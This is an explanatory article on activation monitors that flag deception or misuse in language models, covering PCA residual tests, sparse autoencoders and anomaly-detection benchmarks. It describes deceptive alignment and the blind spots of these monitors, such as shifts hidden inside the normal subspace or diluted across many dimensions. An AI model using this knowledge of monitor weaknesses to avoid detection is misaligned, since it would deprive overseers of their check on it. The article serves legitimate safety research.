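# Activation monitors that separate dense normal structure from sparse residuals

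## What is an activation monitor, and what are its dense and sparse parts?

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alarm when that state suggests deception or misuse. Developers want such monitors because the model's text can look harmless even when these problems are present. One approach, taken from statistics, describes ordinary activity as a background of a few patterns that are almost always present, then looks for rare additions to it.

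### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current vector and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

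An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a reply of 500 tokens yields 500 activations at every layer. The individual numbers in the vector mean little. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The model represents information as directions, each of which may involve every coordinate.

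In statistics, a residual is what remains of an observation after subtracting a model's prediction. The term "subspace residual" below always has this meaning, which is unrelated to the residual stream.

### Probes and anomaly detectors

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. The simplest kind fits a direction θ so that θ·x, where x is the activation, is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. Since a text has many tokens, the builder must also decide how to combine their activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tried using the average activation and the last token's activation, among other choices, in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

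Fitting an anomaly detector requires no bad examples. The builder collects reference data, which are activations from traffic assumed to be normal, and fits a description of them. The detector then scores each new activation by how poorly it matches that description. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the reference mean and uses the reference covariance to give more weight to directions in which the reference data vary little.

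Either kind of monitor produces a score, to which its operator applies a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. Even a 1% rate produces ten thousand false alarms in a million ordinary conversations. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold and is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four normal replies score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two deceptive replies score 3.5 and 5. The deceptive reply scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. But any threshold low enough to catch both deceptive replies also flags at least a quarter of the normal ones. Researchers therefore often report both AUROC and the share of bad cases that a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 5%.

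Probes do better than detectors when good labels are available. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) found that on Llama 3 8B, a linear probe trained with unsafe examples reached an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.913 for a Mahalanobis detector fitted on safe data alone. They argue for detectors because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing before anyone has labelled them, and a classifier fitted to the old ones may generalise poorly. However, a detector can flag anything unusual, including a harmless request on a subject missing from the reference data.

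Deception is especially hard to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on a model's beliefs and goals, which transcripts don't show directly. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice produces falsehoods, but probably as a trained reflex, without trying to make anyone believe them. A model instructed to play a liar may simply be following those instructions within a fiction. Some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, so its false statements are arguably honest. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to rerun the model in altered versions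 of the scenario and see how its behaviour changes.

Real cases are also rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that training may have removed most bad behaviour, or that a deceptive model may misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using models, had few real instances of concealment and equivocation for training probes on GLM-4.7-Flash, so it used another model to write matching deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 scenario templates. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes another approach, training on statements that the surrounding context shows to be false. These labels do not depend on what a particular model believes, so one dataset works for many models. However, a false statement is not necessarily a lie, so this data is only a substitute for real cases.

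Plentiful normal data can make up for some of this. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 over balanced training, both on spam and on a test of honesty. An anomaly detector needs no positive examples for fitting, but measuring whether it catches deception still requires the labelled cases that Smith and colleagues say are missing.

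### Background, departures and remainder

Imagine a fixed camera above a town square. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, used surveillance video of this kind as an example of data with two layers. The background is nearly the same in every frame, so a few patterns suffice to describe it. The moving objects are sparse, in that they cover only a few pixels at a time. The corresponding model of an activation is

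x = μ + Pz + Ds + e

| Symbol | Meaning | In the camera picture |
|---|---|---|
| x | one activation | one frame |
| μ | mean of the reference data | the average view of the square |
| P | a few fixed directions, which span the normal subspace | ways in which the whole view changes, such as fading daylight |
| z | position along those directions, nearly always non-zero | the state of the light at this moment |
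| D | a large dictionary of fixed directions | everything that might cross the square |
| s | strength of each dictionary entry, nearly always zero | what is crossing it now |
| e | unexplained remainder | sensor noise, and anything the other terms miss |

The builder estimates μ, P and D once from data, while z, s and e change with every token. "Dense" and "sparse" refer to how often the coefficients are nonzero, not to how large or important they are.

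Sparsity is harder to see in an activation than in the camera example, where a pedestrian covers only a few pixels of the raw video. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so a concept in a language model is not confined to a small set of them. The sparsity appears only after one rewrites the activation in terms of the dictionary D.

A sparse departure is not suspicious in itself, since ordinary text about bridges activates dictionary entries for bridges. A monitor therefore needs a record of which entries are normally active, and when. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a very simple version that counts the entries that are active on a new input but never were on the trusted data. Misbehaviour might also appear elsewhere in the equation, as a strange value of z, or in e if the dictionary has no entry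 for it.

### Finding the parts

Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies μ and P. One subtracts the mean from every reference activation and finds the direction along which the centred data vary most. This is the first principal component; in symbols, it is the unit vector v that maximises ‖Yv‖, where each row of Y is a centred activation. The next component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k components become the columns of P. For a new activation, PCA estimates z as Pᵀ(x − μ), and the subspace residual is

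r = (x − μ) − PPᵀ(x − μ).

Substituting the full model for x cancels the term Pz and gives r = (I − PPᵀ)(Ds + e), where I is the identity matrix. The subspace residual r therefore mixes the sparse part, Ds, with the unexplained remainder, e. It leaves out any portion of either that lies inside the normal subspace, because PCA counts that portion as background. The classical alarm, the Q-statistic, is the squared length of r.

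PCA cannot supply D, because it yields at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Language models seem to represent more features than that, a condition called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension. One feature pushes the value up and the other pushes it down. If both are rarely active, they are seldom active together, and a rule that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly. Any linear rule leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Recovery therefore depends on both sparsity and a nonlinear decoder.

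A sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines the two. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out a standard version. An encoder computes the strength of each dictionary entry, or latent, as sᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ sᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

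‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ sᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each active latent in proportion to its strength, scaled by the constant λ, so a latent stays at zero unless it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

The dictionaries can be very large. Chen and colleagues give typical figures of 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 latents, of which about 100 are active on an input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Others related to deception, though Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so e could account for up to 35%. Shi and colleagues describe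 such a remainder as "unmodeled structure or noise", and we can't tell which it is from its size alone.

An ordinary SAE has no separate term Pz, so its latents must also represent the background. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines the latents that do this. Many come in opposite pairs, because a latent's strength cannot be negative and so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others relate to how uncertain the model is about the next token.

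Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They removed the subspace that these latents span from the activations of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense ones reappeared. This is good evidence that the activations themselves have a dense part. But Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a frequently used subspace than for a constant background.

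### Where the idea comes from

The statistical half of the design began in industrial quality control. In *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), Jackson and Mudholkar proposed tests of whether the part of an observation that PCA doesn't capture is too large to be normal. By 1995, when MacGregor and Kourti published a review, process computers routinely recorded many variables, and PCA had become one of the main ways to monitor them together.

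In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot applied these methods to computer networks in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. They measured traffic on two backbone networks, one with 41 links and the other with 49, and found that three or four principal components captured the vast majority of the variance. They treated the first four as normal and looked for surges in the rest. In one week of data, the method caught all nine of the large anomalies that a separate analysis had identified and raised one false alarm in 999 normal measurements.

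The link to AI safety dates from November 2022, when Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlined a research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposed finding an explanation of the model's predictions on normal data, then checking whether that explanation also covers a new case.

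This differs from searching for odd inputs, because a model may process a bizarre input in the usual way and an ordinary input through an unusual mechanism. Christiano hoped the method would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model answers honestly during training only because doing so serves a hidden goal, and answers falsely once that serves the goal better.

"Reason" is hard to define. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation, and Erik Jenner reported in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there was no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. Activation monitors work without a definition by treating an activation that is statistically unlike the reference data as a sign of an unusual reason. This proxy is crude because a new topic can also produce unfamiliar activations, but more ambitious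 methods have so far offered little advantage over it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes the group's detectors that estimate how interventions inside a model would change its output, and reports that none consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations.

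## How does a PCA residual test decide that something is abnormal?

A PCA residual test measures how far a new observation lies from the normal subspace, and flags it as abnormal if ordinary variation would rarely put it that far away. Engineers still monitor chemical processes with the version Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979, and the same calculation works on activations.

### The procedure

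The builder first subtracts the mean μ from every reference observation. When the measurements have different units, it is common to divide each one by its standard deviation too. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) does this with the temperatures, pressures and flow rates of a reactor. PCA then finds a series of directions in decreasing order of variance. The variance of the reference data along direction j is λⱼ, the j-th eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. (This λⱼ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty λ of an SAE.) The first k directions span the normal subspace.

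There is no agreed rule for choosing k, the number of components in the normal subspace. Nomikos and MacGregor suggest cross-validation, which leaves out each batch in turn and checks whether adding another component improves the prediction of that batch. Lakhina and colleagues instead looked at how their data moved along each component over time. They assigned the first component with a jump of more than three standard deviations, and all later components, to the abnormal subspace. The choice matters because an anomaly inside the normal subspace does not appear in the residual.

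For a new observation x, the projection gives coordinates z = Pᵀ(x − μ) and leaves the subspace residual r. Two numbers summarise the result:

Q = ‖r‖²

T² = z₁²/λ₁ + z₂²/λ₂ + … + z_k²/λ_k

Q is the squared distance from x to the normal subspace, and T² measures how far x lies from the center within that subspace. Suppose the temperature and pressure in a vessel normally rise and fall together. A run with both extremely high keeps this relationship but has unusual values, which raises T². A hot run at low pressure breaks the relationship, which raises Q. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the Q and T² charts as complementary. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) treats an observation as potentially faulty if either statistic exceeds its limit. If each statistic has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined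 rate is close to 2%.

Nomikos and MacGregor's reactor data show why both measures are useful. DuPont supplied records of 55 polymer batches, with ten variables measured at 100 points in each batch. A preliminary analysis with two principal components picked out seven batches as abnormal. Six stood out by their position inside the normal subspace, and the seventh only by its Q. However, neither measure clearly flagged batches 40, 41 and 42, whose final quality was well outside the acceptable limit.

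The squared Mahalanobis distance equals T² plus the sum of zⱼ²/λⱼ over the discarded directions. Q sums zⱼ² over the same directions without dividing by the variances λⱼ.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose that normal observations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with a known covariance matrix. As Ding and Kolaczyk (2011), in *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, explain, Q then has the same distribution as the sum of λⱼZⱼ² over the discarded directions, where the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables. If every discarded λⱼ is 1, this is a chi-square distribution, and any statistics package will supply its percentiles. Unequal eigenvalues give no such simple answer, so Jackson and Mudholkar proposed an approximation. It uses three sums over the discarded eigenvalues, from j = k + 1 to the last:

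φ₁ = Σ λⱼ,  φ₂ = Σ λⱼ²,  φ₃ = Σ λⱼ³

and a power computed from them:

h₀ = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃ / (3φ₂²).

The mean of Q is φ₁ and its variance is 2φ₂. But Q cannot be negative and has a long right tail, so a normal curve with that mean and variance can fit badly. Raising Q/φ₁ to the power h₀ pulls the tail in. The result is roughly normal, with mean 1 + φ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/φ₁² and standard deviation √(2φ₂h₀²)/φ₁. The threshold lies c_α standard deviations above that mean, where c_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 1% false-alarm rate, c_α is about 2.33. Undoing the power and multiplying by φ₁ converts the threshold back to the scale of Q:

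Q_α = φ₁ [ c_α√(2φ₂h₀²)/φ₁ + 1 + φ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/φ₁² ]^(1/h₀)

Box's older approximation uses a scaled chi-square distribution. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) recommends it on the grounds that the two approximations agree only when φ₂² is close to φ₁φ₃, which is uncommon. However, their disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate.

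Jackson and Mudholkar pointed out that assuming a known covariance matrix is reasonable for many quality control applications, and a plant with years of records comes close to meeting that assumption. With fewer observations, PCA can overfit by fitting its directions to chance variation in the reference sample. Residuals then tend to be larger on new normal data than on the reference data, so the threshold is too low.

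The Gaussian assumption may matter less. Lakhina and colleagues cite Jensen and Solomon's result that the Q-statistic changes little even when the data are far from Gaussian, and suggest this as a reason the test worked on traffic whose distribution they had not closely examined. As a precaution, *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes, sets the limit for each statistic at the larger of the theoretical 99th percentile and the one observed in the training data. It confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples above a limit.

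### A five-dimensional example

Take five uncorrelated measurements with mean zero and variances 100, 25, 1, 1 and 1. The principal components are then just the five axes, and the first two account for 125/128 of the variance, or about 98%. With k = 2, the discarded eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1. So φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ all equal 3, and h₀ = 1 − 18/27 = 1/3. The transformed variable has mean 0.926 and standard deviation 0.272, which puts the 1% threshold at

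3 × (0.926 + 2.326 × 0.272)³ ≈ 11.4.

The exact chi-square value is 11.3. A normal approximation without the power transformation would give 3 + 2.326 × √6 ≈ 8.7, which would put the real false-alarm rate above 3%.

Point A lies at the mean except for a shift of 4 along the third axis. Its Q is 16, so the test flags it, while its T² is 0. A monitor that measured only distance from the mean would miss A, because A is 4 units away and normal points are typically about 11 units away. A point 40 units out along the first axis has a Q of 0, so the Q test doesn't flag it, but its T² is 1600/100 = 16, which is above the 1% limit of 9.2 for two components.

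The Mahalanobis distance also catches A, but only narrowly, because its square is 16 and the 1% limit for five dimensions is 15.1. The limit rises with the number of dimensions because each one adds its own ordinary variation.

Q has the same problem when PCA discards many directions. In the example, a shift of 4 along the third axis on top of ordinary variation would trigger the alarm about 82% of the time. Ding and Kolaczyk derive a formula for this probability in high dimensions, again assuming that every discarded direction has variance 1. With 10,000 dimensions, 30 retained components and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives only an 18% chance of catching a shift of 10 along one discarded direction, and an 87% chance of catching a shift of 20. A shift of 10 is ten standard deviations, which would be obvious to anyone who knew which direction to watch. Activations also have thousands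 of dimensions, which is a strong reason to search the residual for a sparse departure instead of relying on its length alone.

### A week of network traffic

Lakhina and colleagues had to find traffic surges that were hard to see in their raw data. Traffic between two cities crosses several links of a backbone network, where it mixes with traffic between other cities. A spike in traffic between one pair of cities may be barely visible on any single link, but it raises the traffic on every link along its route at the same time.

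The data came from Sprint's European network (49 links, two separate weeks) and from Abilene, an American academic network (41 links, one week). Each observation was a vector of the traffic on every link in a ten-minute interval, so a week gave 1,008 observations. The first two components followed the daily rise and fall of traffic across the whole network. Later components contained isolated spikes, and the three-standard-deviation rule left four components in the normal subspace in each dataset.

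To measure the test's accuracy, they needed a separate list of true anomalies, so they looked for unusual deviations in the records of each individual flow, which the residual test did not use. One method modelled a flow as a sum of eight regular cycles, with periods from an hour and a half to a week, and measured the departure from that model. The other predicted each value from a weighted average of recent ones. They ranked the departures by size and took the few that were much larger than the rest as the anomalies to detect. The table gives the results with a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

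| Data | True anomalies from | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, week 1 | Cycles | 9 of 9 | 1 of 999 |
| Sprint, week 2 | Cycles | 7 of 11 | 0 of 997 |
| Abilene | Cycles | 5 of 6 | 10 of 1,002 |
| Sprint, week 1 | Recent average | 4 of 5 | 6 of 1,003 |
| Sprint, week 2 | Recent average | 3 of 4 | 4 of 1,004 |
| Abilene | Recent average | 2 of 3 | 13 of 1,005 |

The first row, the week already mentioned, shows the best results. Across the three weeks, the test found 21 of the 26 anomalies on the first list and 9 of the 12 on the second. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a week, but the test raised at least ten on Abilene. Lakhina and colleagues inspected the false alarms and concluded that most were real anomalies whose size the flow-by-flow methods had underestimated. They may well be right, but their explanation also shows how much a measured false-alarm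 rate depends on the quality of the labels.

They therefore ran a second test with anomalies of known size. They added one large spike at a time, covering every flow at every time step of a day, and the residual test detected 93% of the spikes on Sprint and 90% on Abilene. Spikes too small to matter set off the alarm 15% of the time on Sprint and 5% on Abilene.

The residual also helps locate the cause. Each flow adds traffic to a fixed set of links, so it pushes the observation in a fixed direction. For each flow in turn, Lakhina and colleagues subtracted the amount of extra traffic that best fitted the residual, then chose the flow that left the smallest remainder. This identified the right flow for 18 of the 21 detected anomalies on the first list. In the equation x = μ + Pz + Ds + e, the flows' directions form the dictionary D, and the procedure allows only one non-zero entry in s. This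 is a small version of the sparse search that an activation monitor would need, made easier because the network's routing table supplies the dictionary.

The test is guaranteed to detect an anomaly with a large enough residual. Let δ be the square root of the threshold for Q, and suppose the normal part of the observation has a residual no longer than δ. If the anomaly's own residual is longer than 2δ, the total residual must be longer than δ, even if the two point in opposite directions. In the five-dimensional example, 2δ is about 6.7. Point A's shift of 4 is too small to guarantee detection, but the test catches A because nothing else in the observation offsets the shift.

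### Residuals inside image classifiers

Most tests of this method on neural networks have used image classifiers. The task is out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. The method is applied to the network's activations, which this literature calls features, usually one vector per image from the layer just before the output.

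Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, used the length of the subspace residual as a score, which they called the feature reconstruction error. They also fitted a probability distribution to the features inside the subspace, which serves the same purpose as T². They used both because an unfamiliar image can project onto an ordinary point in the subspace, and then only the residual shows that the image is abnormal.

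The results varied greatly by layer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. The reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, but only 0.772 at one earlier layer and 0.485 at another, which is no better than guessing. This may be because the layers differ in how many directions their features occupy. Near the output, 29 of 512 directions held 99.5% of the variance. At the layer that scored 0.485, it took 239 of 256, so the normal features had hardly any low-dimensional structure for unfamiliar images to deviate from. Replacing PCA with kernel PCA, a nonlinear version, raised the AUROC at that layer to 0.924. Ndiour and colleagues chose settings such as the retained variance using a separate set of unfamiliar images, which someone monitoring for unknown misbehaviour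 may not have.

### Adding the classifier's outputs

A residual contains no information about which class an image resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined it with the classifier's outputs, which do. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits l₁, …, l_C into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. ViM adds one more logit for an imaginary class, "none of these":

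l₀ = α‖r‖

The constant α is the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual length, so that the imaginary class competes on equal terms. The score is the probability that the softmax then gives to the imaginary class:

ViM(x) = e^(l₀) / (e^(l₀) + Σ e^(lᵢ))

Suppose one class dominates an image, with a logit of 10, and the virtual logit is also 10. The ViM score is then about 0.5. If the residual were a fifth longer, the virtual logit would be 12 and the score about 0.88. Ranking images by ViM score gives the same order as ranking by α‖r‖ − ln Σ e^(lᵢ). The second term is the energy score, an existing detector, so ViM is in effect a sum of two detectors.

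Wang and colleagues tested it on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using four sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows AUROC for BiT, a convolutional network, on two of these sets and averaged over all four. For ViT, a transformer, it shows only the average.

| Score | Textures, BiT | Plants, BiT | Average, BiT | Average, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual length | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 | 0.929 |
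| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| Mahalanobis, by class | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.960 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.962 |

The residual detected textures, which look unlike photographs of objects, very well. It did poorly on plants, where Wang and colleagues think detection depends on subtle differences between similar classes. The residuals were correspondingly longer for textures, with an average length of 8.16, than for plants, with an average of 4.65. ViM outperformed both of its components on every dataset, but it still missed 41% of the unfamiliar images on BiT when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

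The normal subspace can include a large share of the dimensions. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions for BiT and 512 for ViT, and they suggest keeping between a third and two thirds of the dimensions when a network has fewer features than classes. Lakhina and colleagues, by contrast, needed only four of 49 dimensions.

### How residual scores rank now

ViM no longer leads most comparisons, largely because of Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance. In *MahaVar* (2026), this scaling raises the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.67 to 0.87 on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, where ViM scores 0.84. The three methods are nearly level on Swin-B, a transformer, where Mahalanobis++ scores 0.88 and the other two score 0.87. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares detectors across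 many networks on NINCO, a hand-checked set of unfamiliar images. On average, ViM wrongly accepted 51.5% of the images and Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted 45.0%.

The ranking of detectors depends on the network, however. ViM had the lowest error of any detector in that comparison on DINOv2. It was also the best of 21 detectors on a DINOv2 network in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images. Mahalanobis-family detectors did best on six of the eight networks in that benchmark. No detector did well, and the best combination of network and detector still accepted 64% of the unfamiliar images.

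Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, suggest why the ranking of scores changes. They compared 22 scores and found that residual and reconstruction scores were among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers, while other kinds of score did best on convolutional networks. In the convolutional networks, the features of each class clustered tightly around the class mean, which favours scores based on distances to classes or to the boundaries between them. The clusters in the transformers were much looser. The evidence is correlational, and their method for predicting good detectors from this geometry worked well only between similar convolutional networks. If the explanation holds more widely, residual tests may suit language models, whose activations don't have to form clusters for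 a fixed set of classes.

Builders who have examples of unfamiliar data can use them to shape the subspace. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn one subspace for normal features and another for a collection of outliers while retraining the network. Their score is the difference between the two squared residuals. This makes the method somewhat less appealing as an anomaly detector, because the second subspace reflects only the kinds of outlier in the collection.

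Another improvement needs no outliers. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, argue that the plain length of a residual hides useful information because normal residuals vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose two discarded directions have variances of 1 and 0.01. A shift of 0.5 along the second is five standard deviations, yet it adds only 0.25 to Q, which is hard to notice against ordinary variation along the first. MaRS, which uses a small autoencoder in place of PCA, replaces the length with a Mahalanobis distance computed on the residuals. It outperformed the established detectors on three kinds of medical image. With PCA, the same correction would turn Q into the discarded part of the squared Mahalanobis distance. The drawback is that the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate, then have the most influence on the score.

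## Do language-model activations have a stable normal structure?

Language-model activations have a dense background, but it changes with a token's position, its context and the layer, so a single mean and covariance describe it poorly. The PCA test assumes that normal data lie near a low-dimensional subspace, that their mean and covariance stay fixed, that the residuals are roughly Gaussian, and that the reference sample is much larger than the number of dimensions. None of these assumptions holds fully for language models, though most of the failures have a practical fix.

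### Coordinates of extreme size

PCA on raw activations can put nearly all the variance in one or two components. A handful of unusual tokens can produce this result, so it doesn't by itself show that a low-dimensional monitor would work.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of several early language models. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed that coordinate, the new cosine similarities between tokens explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones.

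Larger models show the same peculiarity more strongly. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found activations of about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B, where the median size is 0.2. They occur at two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". The values vary little between texts. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the extreme values with their averages made no difference to Llama 2 7B, but setting them to zero cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. The extreme values are therefore a normal and necessary part of how the model works.

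A monitor at a middle layer can hardly avoid these extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add them and a few late blocks cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14 of 72 and last until blocks 70 and 72. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate, fixed for each model, controls whether a token develops them. Future models might not have them, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress them by changing how the model normalises its activations, without harming its language modelling. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, where the extreme values reappeared inside that channel.

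Extreme activations on first tokens can badly distort a covariance estimate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, the reference data are 500-token texts, and one coordinate equals 2,500 on the first token of each text. Otherwise, every coordinate has a variance of 0.25. The first tokens alone give the extreme coordinate a variance of about 0.002 × 2,500² = 12,500, while the variances of all the other coordinates add up to about 1,024. The first principal component then explains 92% of the variance, but it only separates first tokens from the rest. The standard deviation along this component is about 112, so a shift of 50 along it on an ordinary token would add only about 0.2 to T² and nothing to Q, even though the shift is 100 times the standard deviation among ordinary tokens.

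Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved a related result in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) for the matrix whose rows are the activations of one text. Its largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of the first token's activation, so one very long activation makes the matrix look almost one-dimensional. To confirm the cause, they removed the contribution that creates the extreme values on the first token of Llama 3 8B. The entropy of the singular values, which is near zero when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

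The usual remedy is to drop the start token and rescale each coordinate. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did both in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, when they trained a generative model on one billion activations. The start token has to be dropped first. In the example above, dividing by a standard deviation of 112 before removing the first tokens would shrink that coordinate's ordinary variation to almost nothing, so the monitor would barely detect changes in it. For a model like Mixtral, dropping the first token is not enough, and the builder must also find the affected tokens by the size of their values. A monitor that ignored these tokens would miss anything unusual in them, but they should be easy to model separately because their extreme values vary so little.

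### A dimension that grows along the text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how many directions activations occupy at each token position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure is the effective rank,

d_eff = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The effective rank is k when k directions split the variance equally, and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. The earlier five-dimensional example, with variances of 100, 25, 1, 1 and 1, has an effective rank of about 1.5.

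To estimate the effective rank, d_eff, Lubana and colleagues scaled the activations to unit length and compared pairs taken from different texts at the same position. The average squared cosine similarity of these pairs is 1/d_eff, because vectors spread over more directions are closer to perpendicular. The effective rank rose steadily along the text. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text, so the rise depends on token order. However, the measure does not subtract the mean, so a shared component that fades along the text would also raise the effective rank.

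For a PCA monitor, this probably means a normal subspace with a fixed number of components covers a smaller share of the variation late in a text. A threshold fitted on short prompts would then raise too many alarms in long conversations. The builder can fit a separate subspace for each range of positions, or at least a separate threshold.

### What the dense part encodes

Part of the background tracks position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues classified many of the dense SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

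| Kind of dense latent | What it tracks | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text in all layers |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The topic or entity under discussion | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Last layers |
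| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |

These kinds, together with a pair of latents that follows the first principal component, cover less than half of the dense latents.

The main evidence that dense latents are not a fault of SAE training is the retraining experiment described earlier, which gave the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents either. However, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

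The context-binding latents are hard for a monitor to interpret because their meaning changes from text to text. One pair at layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the output resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the judge model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A monitor can learn the usual range of values along such a direction, but interpreting a particular value requires the context.

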